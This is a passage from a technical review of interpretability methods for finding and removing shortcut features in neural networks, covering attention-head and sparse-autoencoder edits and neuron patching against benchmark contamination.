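The largest direct effect came from one head in GPT-2's last layer, with smaller effects from two heads in the layer before. Eshuijs and colleagues call these Label Heads. Feed-forward layers had almost no direct effect but contributed through the Label Heads, with the first layer contributing most. They suggest that the feed-forward layers retrieve what the model has learned about the name, at the name's position, and that the Label Heads then copy this information to the last position, where it favours one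 label.

As a check, they ran positive reviews with a neutral name and replaced only this circuit's activations with those from a run with the "negative" name. Accuracy fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the "negative" name itself was in the review. The circuit therefore accounts for just over half of the effect, and the rest must come from other parts of the model.

### Head-based Token Attribution

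Eshuijs and colleagues turned this finding into a method for detecting shortcuts, Head-based Token Attribution. It starts from how far a vector *z* in the residual stream pushes the answer towards label A rather than label B,

*D*(*z*) = *z* · (*u*ₐ − *u*ᵦ),

where *u*ₐ and *u*ᵦ are the vectors the model uses to compute the scores of the two labels. The method selects all heads whose output at the last position has a large *D*, positive or negative. It then divides each head's push among the words it attends to. The score of the word at position *i* is

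Σ *A*ᵢ · *D*(*x*ᵢ*W*),

summed over the selected heads. *A*ᵢ is the head's attention weight on that position, *x*ᵢ is the residual stream there, and *W* is the matrix by which the head transforms what it reads. If a head gives a name an attention weight of 0.6 and the transformed vector has a *D* of 2, the name receives 1.2 from that head. A word with a weight of 0.05 and the same *D* receives 0.1.

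The calculation needs only one run of the model and no gradients. It separated planted names from neutral ones better than integrated gradients did. But it assigns the score to the position where a head read the information, which is not always where the information came from. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that a full stop could receive a high score because its position holds information from the whole sentence.

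In reviews without planted names, the method also gave high scores to words such as "good" and to the rating "4/10". So heads that push strongly towards a label can respond to valid evidence as well as names, and switching them off might make some correct predictions wrong.

### Switching off the Label Heads

The next table gives accuracy for one trained model before and after Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the heads with the strongest push.

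| Review | Name in the review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | "positive" name (aligned) | 97.7% | 89.4% |
| Positive | "negative" name (conflicting) | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative | original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | "negative" name (aligned) | 88.7% | 74.8% |
| Negative | "positive" name (conflicting) | 31.6% | 61.8% |

After the edit, a conflicting name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point. Accuracy fell on aligned reviews, as it should after a successful edit, because the names no longer help. The "negative" name now changed accuracy by less than two points, but the edit did not fully remove the effect of the "positive" name, which still raised accuracy by 7 points on positive reviews and lowered it by 11 on negative ones.

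If the Label Heads also respond to ordinary sentiment words, other components must have supplied enough of the same evidence to keep accuracy unchanged. Different heads may instead handle names and sentiment words, since the method selects heads only by how strongly they push the prediction. Comparing the heads selected with and without planted names would show which explanation is right.

### Larger models

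Later work has tested natural shortcuts in larger models, but with a different experiment. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, complete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models often preferred a word associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", as if "not" were absent. Given two candidate answers, they preferred the correct one in 92% to 97% of the sentences without a negation, but in only 45% to 58% of those with one.

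Zhou and colleagues suspected that the shortcut relied on attention in the later layers. From a chosen layer onwards, they restricted attention to the current word and the first position in the text, which holds no useful information, so the heads could no longer bring in information from the rest of the sentence. Accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. Accuracy on sentences without negation had almost reached its normal level by the layer where the restriction began, so the edit reduced it only slightly. Zhou and colleagues call the shortcut "largely disentangled" from the components that produce correct answers to ordinary sentences.

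The gains are somewhat overstated because they come from the layer that worked best on the same sentences, and guessing would score 50%. On sentences without negation, the shortcut also gives the right answer, so high accuracy there doesn't show that the valid computation is intact. In a narrower but more informative test in Llama, restricting attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated sentences, while restricting it around layer 17 increased accuracy. The processing of "not" and the shortcut that overrides it therefore depended on different layers.

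In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) gave logical arguments to ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and asked whether the conclusions followed from the premises. Qwen2.5-32B classified every valid argument with a plausible conclusion as valid, but only 61% of those with an implausible one, such as "Some dogs are cats". They computed a direction for validity by subtracting the mean activations for one answer from those for the other, and did the same for plausibility. In the two models they examined most closely, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 0 means right angles and 1 means the same direction. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations could also reverse its judgement about validity.

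Part of this similarity may come from how they computed the directions. They grouped arguments by the model's answers, and about two thirds of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B labeled valid had plausible conclusions, compared with just over a third of those it labeled invalid. The difference between the two groups' means therefore also reflects plausibility, just as comparing all photographs with and without grass picked up cows in the two-neuron network.

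Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the bias by adding a vector that represents the difference between the two tasks. Overall accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.2%, and the gap between aligned and conflicting arguments fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points. These figures imply that accuracy rose from 64% to 79% on conflicting arguments and fell from 99% to 86% on aligned ones. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) also reports that, in models of several sizes, beliefs about the world interfere with the heads and layers that carry out such inferences.

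Neither study counts shared heads or neurons, and few studies directly count the overlap between a shortcut and the valid feature in transformers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead counts components shared between different tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all tasks had 17 components in common: 14 whole feed-forward layers and 3 attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to each task, so how much sharing a study finds depends strongly on the unit it counts.

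### Why one removal was cheap and the other was not

Neither removal changed ordinary accuracy much. BERT lost 2.9 points on MNLI without its three heads, and GPT-2 stayed within one point on unaltered reviews. The effects differed much more on conflicting examples, where BERT got worse and GPT-2 got better. Eshuijs and colleagues did not test reviews that are hard for reasons other than the actor's name, such as "I expected a good film". Losses on such reviews might barely show in ordinary accuracy, just as BERT's losses on conflicting examples barely showed in its MNLI accuracy.

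The negation experiment suggests that shortcuts a model picks up from natural text are not always harder to remove than planted ones. That shortcut was natural, and late attention could be restricted with little harm. Zhou and colleagues traced it to pretraining, finding that OLMo-2's accuracy on negated sentences dropped early in training and then partly recovered. Removing the same natural shortcuts can also reduce accuracy much more in one model than in another. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) erased the directions for word overlap, negation words and similar cues from models trained on MNLI. On SNLI, another set of sentence pairs, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 62.6% in BERT but only from 84.3% to 82.3% in RoBERTa.

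The number of heads does not explain the difference in lost accuracy either. Removing a single head halved BERT's accuracy on swapped pairs, whereas Zhou and colleagues disabled whole layers of attention with little loss on ordinary sentences. Eshuijs and colleagues did find that a frequent shortcut was concentrated in a few components and a rare one was spread over more, but the rarest names hardly affected accuracy, so there was little for the method to locate. The number of components probably has more effect on how completely an edit removes the shortcut. BERT still relied on word overlap after losing three heads, and the "positive" name kept some of its influence in GPT-2.

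The relation between the shortcut and the task explains more. An actor's name doesn't help determine what a reviewer thought of the film, but comparing two sentences requires matching their words, even though many matches don't prove entailment. Ravuru and Srivastava describe word overlap as logically independent of the right answer, unlike sentiment words, which are part of what a sentiment task measures. Overlap is independent of the label, as they say, but such a cue can still be a necessary step in computing the label.

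Their results are consistent with this without proving it. Erasing the shortcut directions lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points, perhaps because the valid computation depended on them. The directions may also have contained information about the label itself, since all the cues correlate with it. Changing how BERT was trained worked much better. The best method paired BERT with a simple model that was given only the shortcut cues, so learning those cues did less to reduce the training loss. Accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. Unlike removing a cue, training can reduce the model's reliance on it while still letting the model use it as an intermediate step.

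The position of the heads matters too, because a valid computation can depend only on units that come before it. The heads whose removal lost BERT correct predictions were in layers 2 to 4, with most of the network after them, while GPT-2's Label Heads were in the last two layers. The film-review shortcut also passed through the first feed-forward layer, which processes every other word of the review too. Eshuijs and colleagues left that layer in place. Removing it would test whether even a shortcut based on an actor's name has to be removed at the end of its path to avoid losing many correct predictions.

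## Biographies and gender: removing neurons or removing learned features

A neuron or attention head may be too large a unit to edit cleanly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* by removing neurons from a classifier in one experiment and much smaller learned features from the same classifier in another.

The data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in its training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The Waterbirds training set has at least a few examples that conflict with the shortcut, but this one had none. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

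Marks and colleagues built classifiers on two language models, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). They averaged one layer's residual stream over all the words in a biography and fitted a linear classifier to the average, leaving the language model unchanged. Many Gemma layers worked equally well on the training task, so they chose the layer whose classifier did worst on balanced data, which left the most room for improvement.

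They report two kinds of accuracy on the balanced test set. Profession accuracy, *P*, is the share of people whose profession the classifier gets right. Gender accuracy, *G*, is how often its answer matches the person's gender if "professor" counts as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender has a *G* of 50%. Half of the test biographies are aligned and half are conflicting, so if *A* and *C* are the accuracies on the two halves,

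*P* = (*A* + *C*)/2 and *G* = (*A* + 1 − *C*)/2,

which gives *A* = *P* + *G* − ½ and *C* = *P* − *G* + ½. The original Pythia classifier had a *P* of 61.9% and a *G* of 87.4%. It was therefore right about 99% of the time on aligned biographies and 25% of the time on conflicting ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder divides an activation

The smaller units come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations. Its input *x* is a list of numbers, such as the residual stream at one word. The encoder computes an activation for each feature,

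*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ),

where the list *e*ᵢ and the constant *c*ᵢ are learned. For each place they examined in Pythia, Marks and colleagues turned 512 numbers into 32,768 features.

Most of these features are zero for any given input. Training produces this sparsity by penalising the sum of the feature activations, though some newer designs keep only the largest few. In Pythia's residual stream, an average of 54 to 108 features were active at a time, depending on the layer.

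The decoder then multiplies each active feature by a fixed direction *v*ᵢ and adds the results to a constant *b*. This gives an approximation of *x*, and the part it misses is the error term ε:

*x* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + ε.

The autoencoder learns without labels by minimising the squared length of ε plus λ Σ *f*ᵢ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Marks and colleagues trained the Pythia autoencoders on about 2 billion tokens of general text, in which gender and profession are presumably much less closely linked than in the biased biographies.

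Zeroing feature *i* subtracts *f*ᵢ*v*ᵢ from *x* and leaves the other features and the error term unchanged. Like the best edit in the two-neuron network, this edit removes a direction, but only when the feature is active.

An autoencoder for that network could have four features: "grass" with direction (0.8, −0.6), "no grass" with (−0.8, 0.6), "cow" with (0.6, 0.8) and "no cow" with (−0.6, −0.8). A cow on grass has activations (1.4, 0.2), the sum of the "grass" and "cow" directions. Zeroing both grass features leaves only the cow information and brings accuracy to 97.7% in every group. Zeroing "grass" alone fixes accuracy on empty pastures. Accuracy for cows on beaches stays at 34.5% because "no grass" still counts against them, so the experimenter has to find every feature that carries the shortcut.

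### Choosing the features by hand

Marks and colleagues call their method SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. They first used integrated gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifier's answers on the biased biographies. They found 67 important features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.

Next, they looked at the passages that activated each feature most strongly and the words it made the model more likely to predict. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession. For example, they removed one because it responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that responded to "nurse" and "RN". After zeroing the irrelevant features, they refitted the linear classifier on the same biased biographies.

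SHIFT uses no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The person reading the features doesn't need to know the shortcut in advance, but must recognise it when they see it.

This step failed with neurons because Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the important ones. One responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and another to words starting with a capital letter. Machine-learning researchers rated the interpretability of the features important to this task at 81.5 out of 100 on average, and that of the neurons at 36.0.

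### Neurons compared with features

The neuron baseline therefore automatically selects the neurons that contribute most to predicting gender on the balanced data and replaces their activations with their means. This is a strong test of neuron removal because the selection relies on labelled conflicting examples, which SHIFT does not use.

Marks and colleagues fixed the number of neurons at 55 for Pythia and 43 for Gemma, to match the number of features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) instead describes the baseline as a search over 1 to 200 neurons. But its figures for Pythia are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, so it is unclear whether a different number of neurons would have done better.

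The next table compares the edits with an "oracle", a classifier trained on balanced data. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the formulas above.

| Model | Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99% | 25% |
| | Neurons replaced | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 99% | 52% |
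| | SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 93% | 85% |
| | SHIFT, refitted | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95% | 91% |
| | Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92% | 94% |
| Gemma | Original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% | 100% | 36% |
| | Neurons replaced | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% | 99% | 31% |
| | SHIFT | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% | 78% | 75% |
| | SHIFT, refitted | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% | 97% | 93% |
| | Oracle | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% | 96% | 94% |

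Replacing neurons helped Pythia, but much of the gender signal remained. The high accuracy on aligned biographies is not evidence that the information about profession survived, because the classifier can still get those biographies right by using gender. In Gemma, the edit made the classifier rely more on gender. The same thing happened in the two-neuron network when zeroing *h*₂ removed more of the valid signal than of the shortcut.

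Marks and colleagues explain the poor results by saying that the neurons most involved in predicting gender also help predict profession. The Gemma figures fit this explanation, but in Pythia, 55 neurons may have been too few. In a separate test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 features accounted for most of Pythia's behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. A set of neurons therefore accounts for much less of the computation than the same number of features. Replacing more neurons might have removed more of the gender signal, but it is unknown how much this would have harmed predictions of profession.

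When SHIFT zeroed the features in Gemma, accuracy on aligned biographies also fell, from about 100% to 78%, and refitting brought it back to 97%. Refitting could easily have restored the shortcut, because gender still predicted every label in the biased set. But gender accuracy stayed near 50%, which is good evidence that the averaged activations contained little gender information that a linear classifier could use.

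Marks and colleagues did not refit the classifier after replacing neurons, so the neuron baseline should be compared with SHIFT before refitting. An even closer comparison is the version of SHIFT that selects features automatically, using the same balanced data as the neuron baseline. Its profession accuracy was 88.5% in Pythia and 80.8% in Gemma, which was 13 and almost 16 points higher, respectively, than when the same number of neurons was replaced. Zeroing random features had almost no effect.

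Selecting features by hand worked about as well as selecting them with balanced labels. In Pythia, the two methods had the same profession accuracy, but hand selection had higher worst-group accuracy (76.0% compared with 62.9%). In Gemma, selection with balanced labels was better on both measures.

### How much of the effect comes from single words

In a biography, words such as "she" and "Mr" usually reveal the person's gender. Ten of the 55 features removed from Pythia belong to the embedding, which encodes each word before the first layer. Zeroing only these ten gives a profession accuracy of 85.6% overall and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% for zeroing all 55. Zeroing only the other 45 gives about 84% overall but 58.5% in the worst group.

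The embedding autoencoder needs only three active features per token on average, so many of its features probably represent little more than a word or a group of similar words. Removing the features for "she" and "her" at this stage also prevents later layers from using those words to detect gender.

This shortcut can also be removed without an autoencoder, by deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training biographies. A linear classifier on Pythia's layer 1 then reaches 93.7% on the balanced set and 89.2% in its worst group, about the same as SHIFT after refitting. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, it reaches 86.5%.

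The comparison with neurons still holds, because the embedding represents "she" as a pattern across 512 neurons that every other word also uses, so no choice of whole neurons removes only that word. SHIFT also has an advantage over deleting words, because people can discover the shortcut by reading the features, whereas anyone deleting words has to know which ones to delete. But a simple list of the most influential words might have revealed the gender shortcut too. Head-based Token Attribution, which Eshuijs and colleagues used to find actors' names in film reviews, produces such a list.

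The biographies are weak evidence about shortcuts that a model computes from several words together, such as the word overlap that BERT relied on to classify sentence pairs. No single word creates the overlap, so there is no word to delete and probably no embedding feature to set to zero.

### Spurious Correlation Removal

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned the experiment into a benchmark for comparing autoencoders. Their version, Spurious Correlation Removal, replaces the human judge with a probe trained to predict the shortcut. It ranks the features by their contribution to the probe, zeroes the top ones (20 in the main results) and measures the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data. The score is

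*S* = (*A*_abl − *A*_base)/(*A*_oracle − *A*_base),

where *A*_base is the accuracy before zeroing, *A*_abl the accuracy afterwards, and *A*_oracle that of a classifier trained directly on the intended label. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the edited classifier is as good as the oracle.

The Pythia figures above illustrate the calculation. SHIFT before refitting would score

(88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6/31.1 = 0.86,

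and the neuron baseline 13.6/31.1, or 0.44. In Gemma, the scores would be 0.30 for SHIFT and −0.10 for the neurons, because replacing the neurons lowered accuracy. SHIFT removed almost all of Gemma's reliance on gender but still scores only 0.30, since the edit also damaged its ability to recognise professions. A low score can therefore mean that the shortcut is still there or that valid information is gone.

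The benchmark uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the shortcut, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with sentiment as the shortcut. Reviewers can express sentiment in many ways, so deleting a short list of words would probably work less well for sentiment than for gender.

Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. In Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific features at the same time, scored best. The basic ReLU design, which Marks and colleagues had used for Pythia, scored worst. Karvonen and colleagues report that the Matryoshka design led by 30% to 40% on this benchmark and on one other measure. The advantage did not appear in the smaller Pythia-160M.

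Most autoencoder designs scored lower with 65,000 features than with 4,000, although the larger versions reconstructed the activations better. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a larger autoencoder splits one general feature into several narrow ones, so the top 20 cover less of the shortcut. The decline persisted when they zeroed more features, so the limit of 20 does not fully explain it.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, used the benchmark to test a change to how autoencoders learn. For each feature, they forced the encoder's list *e*ᵢ and the decoder's direction *v*ᵢ to have an inner product of exactly 1, which kept the two from diverging. With 65,000 features, this improved the scores in Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity. In Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training was slightly better when up to about 110 features were active at a time, and the new method was better by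 a growing margin above that. They conclude that their method helps more when the autoencoder has to be selective. The Gemma result suggests the opposite, because an autoencoder with more active features is less selective.

### Bird photographs and portraits

Sparse autoencoders also work on image models. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues trained one on the last layer before the output of a ResNet50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds. They measured how strongly each feature's activation correlated with the shortcut, zeroed the 1% of features with the highest correlations, and passed the reconstruction to the unchanged output layer.

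With 25 labelled photographs per group, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 83.3%, and the average over the four groups rose from 82.7% to 90.8%. The average over the other three groups therefore rose from 87.6% to 93.3%, although accuracy in one of them could have fallen. Using labels for waterbirds alone gave almost the same worst-group accuracy, 81.8%.

Refitting the output weights on the same 100 photographs gave 78.4% accuracy in the worst group, less than the autoencoder achieved. In AlexNet, an older network, refitting did better, raising worst-group accuracy from 20.2% to 58.4%, while the autoencoder raised it to 41.2%.

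Ahsan and colleagues say that zeroing the network's own neurons would be catastrophic, but they did not test this. When Le and colleagues zeroed the patch neurons in the related ResNet18, it lost few correct predictions, but most of the shortcut remained.

Accuracy in the ResNet50 experiment was nearly the same whether a small share of the features or 70% of them were set to zero. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that the shortcut and valid features are stably separated. It could also mean that most of the autoencoder's features have little effect on the answer.

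The gains were much smaller in CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions and can classify a photograph by choosing the best-fitting caption. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) zeroed the features that were more active in pictures with the shortcut than in those without it. They edited one layer at a time and chose the threshold that worked best for both overall and worst-group accuracy on validation data.

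The best result on Waterbirds came from layer 2, where worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6% and overall accuracy from 68.8% to 72.0%. On celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise gender and the shortcut was blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and overall accuracy from 92.8% to 93.6%.

When Joseph and colleagues made a stronger edit, allowing accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%, worst-group accuracy reached 36.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on the portraits. The Waterbirds figure was higher than with the weaker edit, but still below the 50% that guessing would give.

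Zeroing CLIP's own neurons did not change worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in any layer. The neurons may still have been important, because the threshold search rejected harmful edits. If zeroing every promising set of neurons did damage, the search would have ended with a set that made almost no difference.

The way Joseph and colleagues chose the features may also have limited the gains. They compared all training pictures with a given background to all those without it, so features for waterbirds could be mistaken for features for water.

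### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

All these edits come after the network has learned the shortcut. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, a method from 2025, removes the unwanted concept during training. The experimenter picks directions that represent the concept, for example from a sparse autoencoder, and removes the part of the activations that lies along them at every training step. After training, the model runs without the edit.

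The earlier example of a unit with input *a·v* + *b·s* shows why this can work. If training deletes *s*, the shortcut weight *b* receives no updates and stays at zero, while the valid weight follows

*a* = 1 − e^(−*t*),

where *t* is time. At time 1.6, *a* is 0.80 instead of 0.55, and *b* is 0 instead of 0.40. The error is 0.20 on all examples, whereas ordinary training gives 0.05 on aligned examples and 0.85 on conflicting ones. Learning the valid feature is faster because the shortcut no longer accounts for most of the error.

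In this example, *b* starts at zero, but a pretrained model may already rely on the shortcut. Because the edit stops *b* from changing, that reliance would return once the edit ends. The deleted directions must also cover the whole concept. If fine-tuning changes earlier layers, they could learn to encode the shortcut in other directions. SHIFT's refitting step keeps the features at zero afterwards, so the reliance doesn't return, and changes only the final classifier, so earlier layers can't learn to encode the shortcut elsewhere.

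### Mixed, missing and unstable features

A sparse autoencoder can also combine the shortcut and the valid feature into one feature. The four-feature autoencoder for the two-neuron network describes a cow on grass with two features, each with an activation of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single "cow on grass" feature pointing along (1.4, 0.2) needs an activation of √2, so the penalty is 1.41λ. The same is true of the other three kinds of picture. An autoencoder with one feature for each kind would reconstruct every activation perfectly with a lower penalty, but zeroing its features could not remove grass while keeping cows.

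A real network represents too many concepts for every combination to have its own feature, but a common combination might still have one. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this is why very sparse autoencoders pack several concepts into each active feature.

They also measured feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one already implies it. For example, a "mammal" feature may not activate for pigs if there is a separate "pig" feature. A feature for female words might likewise not activate for "Mrs", and zeroing it would then leave part of the shortcut in place.

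Some of the shortcut may also be in the error term. The autoencoders for Pythia's residual stream explained 85% to 96% of the variance in its activations. Marks and colleagues kept the error term, which preserves valid information but also any part of the shortcut the autoencoder missed. Ahsan and colleagues used only the reconstruction, so their edit discards both.

Muhamed and colleagues showed how much missing features matter by cutting the Pythia autoencoders to an eighth of their width. Worst-group accuracy on the biographies fell from 76.0% at full width to 48.6%. Refitting raised it only to 57.1%, because the activations still contained gender information and using it helped fit the biased data.

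They then trained the reduced autoencoders on 8 million more tokens of text similar to five sample biographies, and worst-group accuracy rose to 78.8%. The same training raised the full-width result from 76.0% to 88.5%. Part of that gain may come from how they selected the features. They say they used balanced labels, but their figures for the ordinary autoencoders match those that Marks and colleagues obtained by selecting features by hand. After refitting, the full-width versions differed by only half a point.

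Brzozowski and Chung report that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often learn different features, and that about 20% of the features in a standard 4,000-feature autoencoder never become active. Their method made the features more consistent and almost eliminated the inactive ones. Still, a hand-judged list of features applies only to the autoencoder it came from, so anyone who retrains the autoencoder has to judge the features again.

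The results of an edit may be more stable than the features. Ahsan and colleagues trained their autoencoders from three random starts and selected the features again each time. With 25 labels per group, ResNet50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points.

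## Leaked test questions and answer choices: how many neurons can go

Marks and colleagues replaced a fixed number of neurons in each of their biography classifiers, so their results don't show what replacing more would have done. One way to test this is to remove neurons in order of their scores and measure accuracy along the way. If the shortcut has its own neurons and the ranking puts them first, its influence should disappear early, while valid predictions should last much longer. If the same neurons carry both, the two should decline together. But any network fails once enough of it is gone, so these measurements need to be compared with the results of removing randomly chosen neurons.

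### Models that have seen the test

A language model that saw a test's questions during training can answer them from memory. This is a shortcut because the wording of a question predicts the answer on that test but doesn't help on a new one. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced such models by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 25,000 examples that included 657 test questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The questions appeared either once or five times. For comparison, they trained "clean" copies either on general instructions alone or on general instructions plus problems from GSM8K's official training set or another mathematics dataset.

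They gave the neurons two scores. The comparison score measures how differently a neuron behaves in a contaminated and a clean model. It takes the neuron's activation at the last token of each question and computes

*S* = √(mean of (*a*_contaminated − *a*_clean)²).

A large difference doesn't prove that the neuron affects the answers, so the causal score measures what happens to accuracy when a group of neurons is replaced:

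*C* = (fall in contaminated accuracy) + 1 − (fall in clean accuracy).

If the replacement lowers the contaminated model's accuracy from 80% to 70% and the clean model's from 20% to 19%, the group scores 0.10 + 1 − 0.01 = 1.09. A group with no effect scores 1, and so does a group whose replacement lowers both models' accuracy by ten points. The causal score therefore cannot distinguish shared neurons from irrelevant ones, and by design, it ranks the most separable groups highest.

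To save computation, Zhu and colleagues calculated the causal score for blocks of 512 adjacent neurons. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so many neurons in a high-scoring block may be unrelated to the leak. The top 5,000 neurons make up only about ten blocks.

The edit gives these neurons the activations they have in the base model (the version before fine-tuning) on the same text, instead of setting them to zero. It does this for every token the model generates.

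### The curve from 5,000 to 20,000 neurons

When Zhu and colleagues patched 5,000 neurons, the contaminated model's accuracy fell to about the clean model's level, while the clean model's accuracy barely changed. That is 1.4% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B and 1.1% of those in Mistral-7B. After 20,000 neurons, both models began to decline. The next table gives accuracy on the leaked questions before and after patching 5,000 neurons.

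| Added training data | Llama before | Llama after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.5% | 18.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Test questions, once | 40.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| Test questions, five times | 80.0% | 30.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% |
| General instructions only | 20.2% | 21.5% | 42.5% | 43.0% |
| Official training problems | 35.0% | 28.5% | 49.6% | 45.3% |
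| Another mathematics dataset | 19.5% | 19.0% | 39.5% | 38.2% |

The stable accuracy of most clean models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the patch moves a model back towards its base version and these models had hardly moved away from it. Llama trained on general instructions scored less than two points above the base model, so undoing its fine-tuning could not lower its accuracy much.

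For the models trained on the official training problems, patching removed 39% of the gain over the base model in Llama and 45% in Mistral. For the models that had seen the test questions five times, it removed 81% and 89%. Patching therefore affected memorised answers more, but it also removed part of the legitimate gain.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this loss to the format of the problems, which a model can also learn from the training set. Their results on MAWPS, another collection of school problems, support this explanation. The same Llama model improved from 39.9% to 45.2% after patching, which would be surprising if the patch had damaged its arithmetic. Across the seven fine-tuned Llama models they checked, changes in accuracy ranged from −3.7 to +5.4 points on MAWPS and from −1.7 to +1.6 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

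Setting the neurons found with GSM8K to zero also reduced the effect of other leaks. The accuracy of a Llama model trained five times on MAWPS test questions fell from 83.2% to 38.5% on that test, while that of a clean model trained on similar problems fell only from 37.8% to 37.0%. The neurons therefore do more than store the answers to particular GSM8K questions. But the same neurons did not work in other architectures, so Zhu and colleagues had to search again for Llama-3-8B.

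### Shared neurons with restored values

Patching in old activations can remove a memorised answer even from a shared neuron. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, with random wrong answers for 5% of the training examples. The models first learned to add, giving the right sums even for the examples with wrong answers, and only memorised the errors later. The parts of the network that produced memorised answers overlapped heavily with those that did the reasoning.

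The correct answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the model had memorised 6108. One neuron's activation on this sum was 2.07 before memorisation and 0.18 afterwards, while its general pattern of activity on other sums stayed much the same. The neuron still helped with addition, so setting it to zero would barely change its activation on the memorised sum but would disrupt other sums for which it should be active.

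When Du, Mondorf and colleagues replaced a whole upper layer's activations with those from before memorisation, the model lost most of its memorised errors but still added new numbers correctly. If the 5,000 neurons in Llama and Mistral work similarly, they could be shared by shortcut and valid features even though patching them did little harm. Zhu and colleagues did not test setting neurons to zero, so their curve shows how far the leak's effects can be undone, but not how many neurons the model can do without.

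The decline after 20,000 neurons has at least two possible explanations. The patch may reach lower-ranked neurons that both models need for mathematics. It may also combine old and new parts that no longer work together, because fine-tuning also changed the attention heads, which the patch does not change.

In an experiment on another leak, such a mixture did worse than either of the models it combined. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had apparently memorised answers to public mathematics tests in pretraining. Further training with rewards unrelated to good reasoning made the model retrieve more of these answers. Its accuracy on suspected leaked questions from one test rose from 50% to 88%. A model with the new weights in layers 21 and 22 and the old weights everywhere else reached only 32%.

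Patching random neurons could help distinguish between the two explanations. If patching 20,000 of them causes the same decline, the ranking has little to do with it. Zhu and colleagues plotted curves for random neurons, but they give no numbers for them in their discussion. Patching only the neurons ranked between 5,000 and 20,000 would also help, because it would leave out those that best separate the two models.

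Yan and colleagues also tried a much smaller edit. When a probe in layer 19 estimated that the model was about to use a memorised answer, the edit halved the activations of 50 neurons in that layer. They tested it on 128 questions that the model had answered correctly only after the extra training. The probe triggered the edit on 79 of these, and 19 answers became wrong.

The probe never triggered the edit on three newer tests, so accuracy there did not change. Those results show that the probe was selective, but they do not show whether the 50 neurons also support valid reasoning. On a fourth test, the probe triggered the edit on three of 100 questions, and accuracy fell from 36% to 35%.

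### Neurons that dominate multiple-choice answers

Unlike the experimenters who worked with leaked questions, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, had no known shortcut to look for. They assumed that some of the neurons with the most influence on an answer rely on correlations specific to a dataset, and that removing them would make the model use more general knowledge.

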